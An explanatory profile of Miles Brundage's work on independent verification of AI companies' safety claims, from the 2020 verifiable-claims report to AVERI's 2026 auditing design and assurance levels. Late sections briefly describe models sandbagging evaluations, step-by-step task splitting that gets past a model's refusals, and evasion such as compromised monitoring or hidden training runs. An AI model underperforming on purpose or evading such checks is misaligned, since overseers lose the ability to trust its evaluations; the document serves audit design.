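# Miles Brundage on independent verification of AI companies' safety claims, from the 2020 report on verifiable claims to AVERI

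## The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who has worked since about 2019 on ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about safety. He worked at OpenAI from 2018 to October 2024 and later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026.

Brundage began in energy policy. Brundage's personal website lists two years at ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, then a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018 and a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University, completed in 2019. In an early podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Brundage explained the move to AI by saying that fewer people worked on it and that the impact could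 be very large. Brundage appeared on another podcast, Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), as a co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brundage joined OpenAI the same year as a research scientist on its policy team, and later became head of policy research.

OpenAI is one of a handful of frontier AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than about a year behind the best available. These companies make many statements about their own conduct, some easier to check than others. A principle expresses a value, such as benefiting humanity, that hardly any behaviour flatly contradicts, while a claim is specific enough to turn out false. An audit is a structured check of an organisation's conduct or claims, and in a third-party audit an independent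 outside body does the checking. In 2020 outsiders mostly had principles to assess, because companies did not begin publishing safety frameworks until 2023. These frameworks are company policies on which AI capabilities to treat as dangerous and what safeguards to apply in response.

### From principles to claims

More than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published AI ethics principles. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that such principles were not binding and that people outside a company could rarely tell whether it followed them. Rivals cannot tell either, which gives each a reason to cut corners. According to VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, once read an ethics principle aloud to some engineers,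 who said it would not change how they did their jobs. Haydn Belfield, one of the report's lead authors, told the *Financial Times*: "we wanted to know how to tell if these are really true". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Belfield worked, reprinted the remark.

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society discussed trust in AI. Five people then led the writing as equals: Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Belfield and Shahar Avin of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang, of McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, who did part of the work while at OpenAI. The report has 59 authors in all, and those other than the five leads contributed to it but did not necessarily agree with every point. As reviewers' comments came in, the five narrowed the subject from trust in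 general to claims that someone could verify. They acknowledged gaps in their process, including that women made up fewer than a third of the workshop's participants and that nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can judge as more or less likely to be true, using evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof that a system has some property. Such a proof gives certainty as long as its assumptions hold. In 2020, formal verification could not handle most machine-learning models of realistic size, and nobody had a mathematical definition of "safe" to use in a proof. The paper therefore accepts degrees of confidence instead of requiring certainty.

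The report's sample claims show how much a claim's wording affects whether outsiders can check it. An outsider with access could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" by comparing the company's conduct with those protocols. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to check this way.

Brundage and colleagues turned to the Claims-Arguments-Evidence framework (CAE) to make promises checkable. Engineers use CAE in aviation, nuclear power and defence. A claim is an assertion about a system or part of it, and it may rest on smaller subclaims. Evidence can be design documents, development records, past experience, test results or formal analysis. The argument is the explicit reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim with no support is an assumption, and the layout makes it easy to spot. A CAE structure for a whole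 system is called an assurance case, or a safety case if the top-level claim concerns safety. Some regulators grant a certificate only once the argument satisfies them.

Suppose a company asks its users a sensitive yes-or-no question and promises to respect their privacy. That promise is a principle, but a coin-flip survey described in the report lets the company make a firmer claim. Each person flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will then say yes with probability 3/4 (1/2 from answering truthfully and 1/4 from the second coin), while someone whose true answer is no will say yes with probability 1/4. The company can now claim that no recorded answer shifts the odds on a person's true answer by more than a factor of three, because (3/4) ÷ (1/4) = 3. That calculation is the argument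 for the claim, and the evidence would be the survey software, logs of its runs and tests of its random numbers. The company can still estimate how many users would truthfully say yes. If that share is *p*, the expected share of recorded yeses is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 40 per cent recorded yeses suggest a true figure of about 30 per cent.

This is a simple case of differential privacy, the addition of controlled statistical noise to protect individuals, which developers can also apply when they train a model. The claim is exact, but it can still mislead, because many people who hear that a company keeps their data private will assume that nobody can learn anything about them. Differential privacy only limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular person's data was in the set. A pattern that holds for everyone of the same age or illness may still reveal something private about that person.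 The report is therefore concerned with who could scrutinise a mechanism, as well as what it could prove in theory.

### The ten mechanisms

A developer may want to make verifiable claims but lack the means. The 2020 report offers a "toolbox" of ten mechanisms, some of which already existed, with a recommendation for each.

| Area | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
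| Institutions | Red teaming (experts play the attacker to find flaws) | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) | Developers should pilot them |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about cases where AI did or could have done harm |
| Software | Audit trails (logs of how people built and ran a system) | Standards bodies should draw up requirements for safety-critical uses |
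| Software | Interpretability (research into how a model reaches its outputs) | Developers and funders should support it, with risk assessment and auditing in view |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and universities should develop security features for AI chips or agree on best practice |
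| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | At least one lab should account in detail for the computing power behind a single project |
| Hardware | Computing power for academia | Governments should fund much more of it, so that researchers can test industry's claims |

Several of these support the auditing at the top of the table. Logs give an auditor records to examine. With careful measurements of computing power, an auditor could notice that a company has more than it reported using on a project, and so find undisclosed work. An auditor could also judge how well a company does its red teaming, which is why the report calls auditing a "meta-mechanism".

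### Third-party auditing

Brundage later returned to auditing as a mechanism. In his 2026 piece *The Launch of AVERI*, he pointed to the 2020 proposal as a clue to the new institute's purpose.

Auditing is useful because developers have fair reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a system, but a company can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can see the secret material under secure conditions and tell the public only whether the company's claims hold up. For some claims, an auditor may not need to see the data, since cryptographic methods can confirm a result without revealing what went into it, as Avin, Belfield and colleagues noted in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). That paper, published in *Science*, was a follow-up by the 2020 report's five lead authors and seven others.

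The examples in the 2020 report mostly concern particular systems: the safety of self-driving cars and medical AI, harmful bias in search engines, and the strength of a privacy guarantee. Audits of whole companies are part of the 2026 design. The 2020 report also leaves open who the auditor should be. An independent body could do the work, backed by government power to police and punish. Government agencies could do it among themselves, or private expert organisations could, alone or in groups. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results, though by the report's own definition this involves no third party. Some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, as Raji, Xu and colleagues observed in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), while others would say that the fee rules out external oversight.

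No established technique for auditing AI existed in 2020, and Brundage and his coauthors suggested that auditors build on Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and similar frameworks. CAE lets auditors use test results, design records and formal analysis to support a single claim, and a fast-moving field needs that flexibility. But CAE doesn't define what counts as a pass, so much depends on the judgment of whoever evaluates the argument.

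That makes it important to keep auditors honest. Brundage and his colleagues relied partly on reputation, since companies in financial accounting prefer credible auditors. But Brundage later recounted that the United States created a board to inspect financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal, which suggests that reputation had not been enough. Brundage and his colleagues also considered licences, but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. They thought a narrower licence might help, for example in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail.

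Audited companies, the biggest firms in the industry or taxpayers could pay for audits, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* did not choose among them. It did mention a scheme that would address both funding and government policy, the "regulatory market", which two of its co-authors, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, had proposed in 2019. A government sets an outcome, such as a certain level of safety in an industry. It then creates or supports private organisations that compete to design and run the technical oversight needed to reach it. In principle, the state gets expertise that it does not have to employ. But overseers who compete for developers' business may do so by being lenient, so the government has to be able to tell whether the industry has reached the outcome, which may be the hardest part with a new kind of AI system.

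On auditing, the report recommended only that a task force research the options, not that audits begin yet. It supported private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

### Limits, criticism and uptake

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Narrow properties are easier to check than general ones, but the public cares about the general ones. An outsider can confirm a model's score on a safety test far more easily than whether the model is safe. Raji and colleagues describe how a company can exploit this gap. Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a civil liberties organisation's test method. The figure had no bearing on how Clearview had collected its face data, which was the subject of legal actions in California,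 Illinois and the European Union.

A checkable claim may also go unchecked because customers and politicians never ask about it. Even if someone shows that a claim is false, the people the system harms may lack the power to make the developer change its behavior. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would be necessary. They added that truthful claims are only part of responsible development, which also depends on a developer's values and how it treats the people its systems affect.

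Later criticism has dealt more with individual mechanisms than with the report as a whole. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) discusses the proposal for a wider community of red-team professionals and warns that developers who pick their own red-teamers may capture the process. Raji and colleagues make a deeper criticism, although they address the general enthusiasm for audits in policy. They surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability. Too often the audited party had selected or paid the auditor, or the auditor had struggled to get access. The 2020 report also recognized these problems but left them to a task force, although evidence from other industries suggests that they determine whether an audit is worth anything.

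Only some of the report's recommendations have caught on, and the report may not deserve credit for those that did. OpenAI announced in April 2020 that it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms", without saying which. Red teaming did catch on, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes organisations commissioning outside experts to attack their systems. A shared database of AI incidents also grew, but the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, had begun building it before the report was published. The 2021 follow-up omits the three hardware mechanisms.

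Bias bounties, which drew the headlines in 2020, have stayed small. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on an image-cropping tool it had already partly withdrawn. It gave entrants one week and paid out $7,000 in all. Kucenko, Dennler and He searched for every such programme up to late 2024 and found five, all American, with prize pools of at most $24,000 (*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025). By the time the 2020 report came out, Google alone had paid $21 million to people who found security bugs, according to VentureBeat.

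Laws began to provide for AI audits before it was clear how to conduct them. The EU's draft AI legislation of 2021 already provided for third-party auditors, as Avin and colleagues pointed out. Yet nearly four years after the 2020 report, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the report's call for a task force almost word for word. By November 2026, New York City, California and the EU all had laws requiring audits or related assessments. But in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho found that there was still no clear standard for an effective audit and that companies and auditors still disagreed about how much of a model an auditor may see.

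## Leaving OpenAI, the case for outside checks, and the founding of AVERI

Brundage stayed at OpenAI for more than four years after the 2020 report came out, finishing as senior adviser for AGI readiness. The job was to tell the company's executives and board how prepared they and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Brundage resigned in October 2024 and the next year co-founded an organisation to promote the kind of outside checks the report had proposed.

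### Reasons for leaving

Brundage explained the decision in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it put out, that he found it hard to write about every topic that seemed important. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but for him they "have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and that the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do, and believed he could do more about the world's readiness from outside.

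Brundage called the position essentially a dream job and wrote that in "many/most cases" people should work at OpenAI, so his account of leaving does not amount to a protest. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, however, quoted a tweet by Haydn Belfield, a lead author of the 2020 report, and treated the resignation as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once berated a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage himself complained about publishing limits in general and did not mention any paper that OpenAI had stopped.

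Brundage also wrote in the post that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leadership to find this controversial. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, and he disliked how the term AGI suggests a single threshold. He treated being on track to be ready when it matters as a separate question, whose answer would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. But he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

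### Why rivals cut corners

Brundage's case for outside checks goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), from a time when all three authors were at OpenAI. The paper starts from the gap between what is good for a company and what is good for everyone else. It gives the example of a car recall over faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car. In the same way, a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial mostly harms the accused, not the court that bought it. Buyers also struggle to judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't reward the safer developer by paying more. And since a company can't pay out more than it owns, it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than that.

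Competition widens the gap because testing takes time and money. If being first is an advantage, a company can get ahead by skipping some tests, which gives its rivals a reason to skip some too. They end up in about the same positions as if they had all been careful, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

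What a company expects of its rivals therefore matters a great deal. Askell and colleagues model this as a game between two companies, using letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are only illustrative. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or to cut corners, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
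| A cuts corners | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would like to be careful together, but A has to choose without seeing what B does. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from cutting corners. Being careful is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, so A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will be careful.

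Suppose A thinks B is as likely to be careful as to cut corners. Being careful is then worth 2 to A and cutting corners is worth 2.5, so A cuts corners. B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 by being careful. Now suppose an auditor whom both companies trust inspects each and confirms that it is being careful. The payoffs stay the same, but each company becomes more confident that the other is being careful, and *p* rises to 0.9. Being careful is now worth 3.6 to A, and cutting corners is worth 2.9.

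That works only if the auditor finds that B is being careful. If the auditor finds that B has been cutting corners, A's best reply is to do the same, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. It also works only because A's payoff from cutting corners against a careful rival is lower than its payoff when both are careful. If cutting corners against a careful rival had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, A would do it even if it were certain that B was careful, and no amount of verification would help.

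A penalty would change A's incentives. Suppose a regulator catches every company that cuts corners and fines it 2 points. The payoff for cutting corners alone falls from 5 to 3, and the payoff when both companies cut corners falls from 2 to 0. A should now be careful if there is any chance that B will be. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the expected fine is 1 point, and cutting corners is again at least as good as being careful. So verification can build trust between companies that would rather be careful and provide evidence for punishing those that would not, but someone else has to impose the penalties.

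The 2019 paper has some evidence for this from other industries. The US nuclear power industry runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

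Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that their model is simple. Real companies can be more or less careful, and may neglect safety without deciding to. They also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. There may not be much of a race, since a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research. Askell and colleagues called it "far from a foregone conclusion" that these problems would arise. Brundage later became more confident that they would, writing in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (2025) that suspicion between competitors could drive corner-cutting and that this was already happening.

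The 2024 post adds a difficulty missing from the table. A company may believe that its rival is careful today and still expect it to change its mind later. One audit cannot resolve that concern, though repeated audits might help.

### Why transparency is not enough

Companies could see more of what others are doing if they all published more. Brundage has supported this up to a point, since anyone can check some published facts. But developers have fair reasons to keep other things secret, as he and his coauthors accepted in the 2020 report. Askell and colleagues concluded that full transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. In the 2024 post, Brundage compared the problem to arms control, where states hesitate to sign agreements because they can't show they are complying without revealing secrets.

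Publishing information also doesn't show that it is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses rules that make developers disclose what data they trained on. Privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate a misleading disclosure, and technical barriers still make it hard to check one against the model. The paper therefore advises governments not to demand disclosures that nobody can verify.

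A company that reviews its own confidential evidence also has a product to sell, which is why Brundage often describes firms as marking their own homework. In 2025 he proposed using several kinds of evidence together. Companies would publish what they can and let independent assessors see some of the rest. They would also protect whistleblowers, so that outsiders could take some comfort if staff stayed quiet. None of these measures is reliable alone. Whistleblower protection, for instance, only helps with problems that an employee has noticed and recognised as serious.

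### From systems to companies and countries

In 2020 Brundage and his co-authors had mostly discussed checks on particular AI systems. By May 2025 he thought this was too narrow, and argued in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that outsiders should pay more attention to the companies as a whole. Some risks can only be seen at the company level. A company might never sell its most capable model but use it internally to build the next one, so a check that begins with a product launch would miss it. Whether thieves can steal a model depends on company practices such as how quickly staff install software updates. Companies also revise their safety policies far less often than they release and alter systems, so assessors with little time can examine the policies more thoroughly.

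Brundage argues that assessors should examine AI companies as well as their models, partly because of what he calls the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, so regulators who measured the exhaust got a false result. An AI developer with enough at stake could similarly show evaluators a different model from the one it really uses. More tests on that model would not reveal the switch, so an assessor would have to look at the company, for example at whether managers had pressured engineers to meet an unrealistic schedule. Brundage does not think such suspicion is always necessary, and would still have assessors test some systems. He suggested extending safety cases from single systems to whole organisations. An organisation's case would also account for how it uses its computing power.

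Governments that want to agree on limits for AI have the same problem as companies A and B. Brundage co-authored two long reports on it in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. States might want to check, for example, that developers release powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security.

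Brundage supports an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but he has also written about the limits of such an agency. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he observed that war broke out even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country. Inspectors cannot make a state follow rules it has decided to break, even when they can establish the facts.

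Even the facts get harder to establish as they become more detailed. Brundage thought it might be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but much harder to track the top thousand. It may also be hard to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to build a weapon, which left time to negotiate. With AI, Brundage wrote, some dangerous changes might take hours or even seconds. He suggested that AI auditors might keep up, but did not claim to know whether they would.

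### How many claims can outsiders check?

The whole argument assumes that people outside a company usually cannot tell whether its claims are true. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this assumption on 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to score whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Only 21 per cent of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

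This is a small study by one author with a custom rubric, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. It covers about five claims per company, too few to rank the companies. A claim that nobody can check may still be true. The exact percentage matters less than the main reasons for failure, which were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the context in which the company ran the test. Companies could fix the first two themselves, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for this purpose. The lack of access most clearly calls for an auditor. The study therefore supports Brundage's premise, but it also suggests that companies could make many of their claims checkable without giving outsiders access.

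The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a related complaint about companies' reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities. It argues that companies often make questionable choices in these tests without explaining why, and that outside testers sometimes find stronger capabilities than the company did. According to the post, it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results, but real accountability would be harder.

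### A think tank for auditing

Brundage and his co-founders launched AVERI publicly on 15 January 2026, together with the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal, but it does not want to become the auditor. "We’re not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers," Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. He expected accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do most of the auditing. AVERI did plan some pilot audits with companies to show that such audits are possible. Brundage described these in the launch post as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

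Few people have all the skills an audit needs, and AI companies can offer those people a lot of money. Brundage's solution is to combine staff from audit firms, AI safety nonprofits and universities with security testers who break into computer systems for a living.

Brundage argues that people don't need to believe in an AI catastrophe to support outside checks. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies, and whole industries grew up to test their safety. For the launch post, Brundage had several AI systems score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive. AI scored far below technologies that could kill fewer people in a single incident. The scores also suggested that scrutiny usually jumps after a deadly accident or grows slowly over decades. Brundage warned readers not to take the details too seriously, and the exercise is better as an illustration than as evidence.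 It does help explain why AVERI is in a hurry, since it hopes to have auditing in place before a deadly accident makes it unavoidable.

### Who pays for AVERI

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has also given money, as have current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered API credits, which pay for the use of their models. AVERI accepts these but takes no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent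 AI auditing institute* (2026).

AVERI warns about conflicts of interest, and its donation from an insurer raises questions about its own. The insurer writes standards for AI and wants audits to check that companies follow them, as Brundage told Kahn. It therefore gains if auditing spreads, but it also has a reason to want accurate audits, since it may have to pay when an auditor misses something. The greater risk is to AVERI's work on standards, because the insurer has its own and may care which ones auditors adopt.

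Donors who work at AI companies may own shares in them or hope to keep their jobs. Brundage answers that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, and an employee's gift is different from a company's. But it is still awkward for an institute devoted to verification, because outsiders can't easily check the donors' motives.

No single donor provides most of the money, so AVERI could survive losing any one of them, but donors with ties to the industry may still share an outlook. The credits are a smaller worry than cash would be, although a company could withdraw them. AVERI's pilots also need access from companies, which is more valuable than credits. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered his future organisation funding, credits and early use of its models, with no right for OpenAI to review what the organisation published. He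 put off a decision because accepting might harm the organisation's independence, or the appearance of it. AVERI has since compromised by accepting credits but not cash. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses, among other subjects, how AVERI balances closeness to the industry with independence from it.

### Work on standards, tools and policy

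AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage regards AEF-1 as a "bronze standard" and wants a gold one, with enough detail for an auditor to act on. It would have to specify, for example, when a company should tell auditors about its training process and whether those conversations should take place on the company's premises. Auditors might also use company laptops to benefit from the company's security.

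BenchRisk, a paper and online platform from Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor, offers a way to assess benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers rely on to argue that a model is safe. Benchmarks can be poor, and an auditor could use BenchRisk to evaluate a company's private tests and report on their quality without revealing the questions.

Auditors also need oversight. AVERI has proposed an AI version of the board that inspects US financial auditors, with salaries high enough to attract experts and the power to impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposed board was still on AVERI's research agenda for 2026, alongside rules on access and conflicts of interest, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page for researchers seeking mentors. Brundage has warned that if demand for audits grows too fast, auditors may produce many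 poor ones to meet deadlines and make a profit. In the example of the two companies, an audit that everyone passes would give A no new reason to trust B.

AVERI still wants more demand for audits, and hopes that much of it will come from private business. Large customers could insist on an audit before buying a model, and insurers before covering one. Investors also have a reason to ask for audits, particularly if AI companies sell shares to the public and could face lawsuits over risks they failed to examine. Brundage also wants legal protection for auditors who report findings that a company dislikes. His first choice, set out in 2025, was a US federal law that fines companies for breaking specific safety standards and rewards them for reporting mistakes honestly. States have acted sooner. Illinois has passed a law under which audit obligations begin in 2028, though the NYU Stern Center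 for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the audit as relatively modest because it checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework.

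## The 2026 design for auditing frontier AI companies

Brundage wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that accompanied AVERI's launch, with AI safety researchers and governance experts. There were more than 30 of them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Not all of them endorse the whole paper. It describes the audits themselves, whereas the 2020 report had asked for a task force on auditing.

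Auditors in this design both verify and evaluate. They verify a specific claim, commitment or property by checking whether it is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used for training. They also evaluate AI systems and the organisations that run them by measuring or analysing their properties. Auditors need to do both because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives them little to verify. They would therefore also compare its conduct with laws, industry practice and its own policies. Both verification and evaluation require access to non-public information.

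The design covers companies that develop frontier AI and keep their models' weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

### Four kinds of risk

Auditors would concentrate on harms that they can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. The paper sorts these into four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
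- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files.
- Information security failures, such as the theft or sabotage of a model.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and his co-authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident fitted the list except those involving other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations. This is a modest test, since a database of known incidents cannot include a theft that nobody noticed. The list deliberately leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

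### Why the auditor examines the whole company

An auditor can be right about one part of a company and still mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and his co-authors call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

An auditor who finds a company's main chatbot well controlled and treats it as typical of the company's systems has fallen into portfolio blindness. The same company may run an internal research model with far wider permissions, or supply a government customer with a version that has fewer safeguards. Configuration drift occurs when the product changes so that the audit no longer describes it, even though the model is the same. For example, a week after the audit, engineers might connect the chatbot to a new tool or loosen the filter that blocks dangerous requests.

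A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses to help with a crime in a single chat may still help when software leads it through a long series of steps that each look harmless. Conversely, strong controls can make a risky model fairly safe to use.

The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

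To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. If a company cannot say what some of its chips are doing, it may not understand its own activities or may be hiding something. Examining governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under.

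*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the audit scope in Brundage's design as the most expansive in the literature. It also notes that nobody has proposed auditing whether a company's staff understand what they are building. The interviews in Brundage's design mostly concern how staff make decisions, which may not be enough once AI systems do much of the research.

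### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Auditors mainly look for mistakes at the two lower levels, and also look for deliberate deception at the two higher levels.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
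|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box: mainly the outputs of several model versions, plus a few internal documents | Grey-box: some model internals, safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | White-box: all models and training data, and any process or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections |
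| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered chips | Completely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in cryptography |
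| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels are little more than guesses. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and AAL-4 as infeasible, at the time of publication.

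They recommended AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be defined as those that, in the past year, had produced a system within three months of the best available at the time. In some professions, AAL-1 would not count as an audit because the auditor takes so much on trust. AAL-2 corresponds to what accountants call reasonable assurance, the ordinary standard for auditing a company's accounts.

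### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company says that its new model is not good enough at cyberattacks to reach the threshold in its safety framework.

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks giving the model hacking tasks, with the company's filters switched on and then off. If the model does badly, the auditor can say that these tests found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel attacks. This doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. A more skilled tester might have got better results, the model might have underperformed on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging), or the company might have supplied a weaker model than the one it sells.

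An auditor at AAL-2 has months to check these possibilities. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. They also compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the public product to check whether both are the same model. After reading the release records and interviewing staff, the auditor can report that the company ran its tests as described, that the model scored below the threshold, and that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor could still miss a second model that the company trained for hacking and didn't disclose.

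At AAL-3, the auditor looks for that second model through compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. In an illustrative example, a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs account for 70 million, 2 million are missing. Training a large model from scratch might take 20 million, so the company cannot have hidden that within the month, although ten months of similar gaps would be enough. Adapting an existing model for cyberattacks might take only 50,000 chip-hours, so the missing time would be enough to do that 40 times. The auditor can therefore say that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed size, provided the logs are genuine.

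AAL-4 drops that assumption. The chips would produce cryptographically signed evidence of how they are set up and what they are running, a technique called hardware attestation. Several independent teams would make surprise visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report thefts or unaccounted computing power. Even if the company had tried hard to cheat, the teams could then say that it had not adapted a model for cyberattacks. A trick that no one had thought of could still fool them. Brundage and his co-authors have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to exploit any gap.

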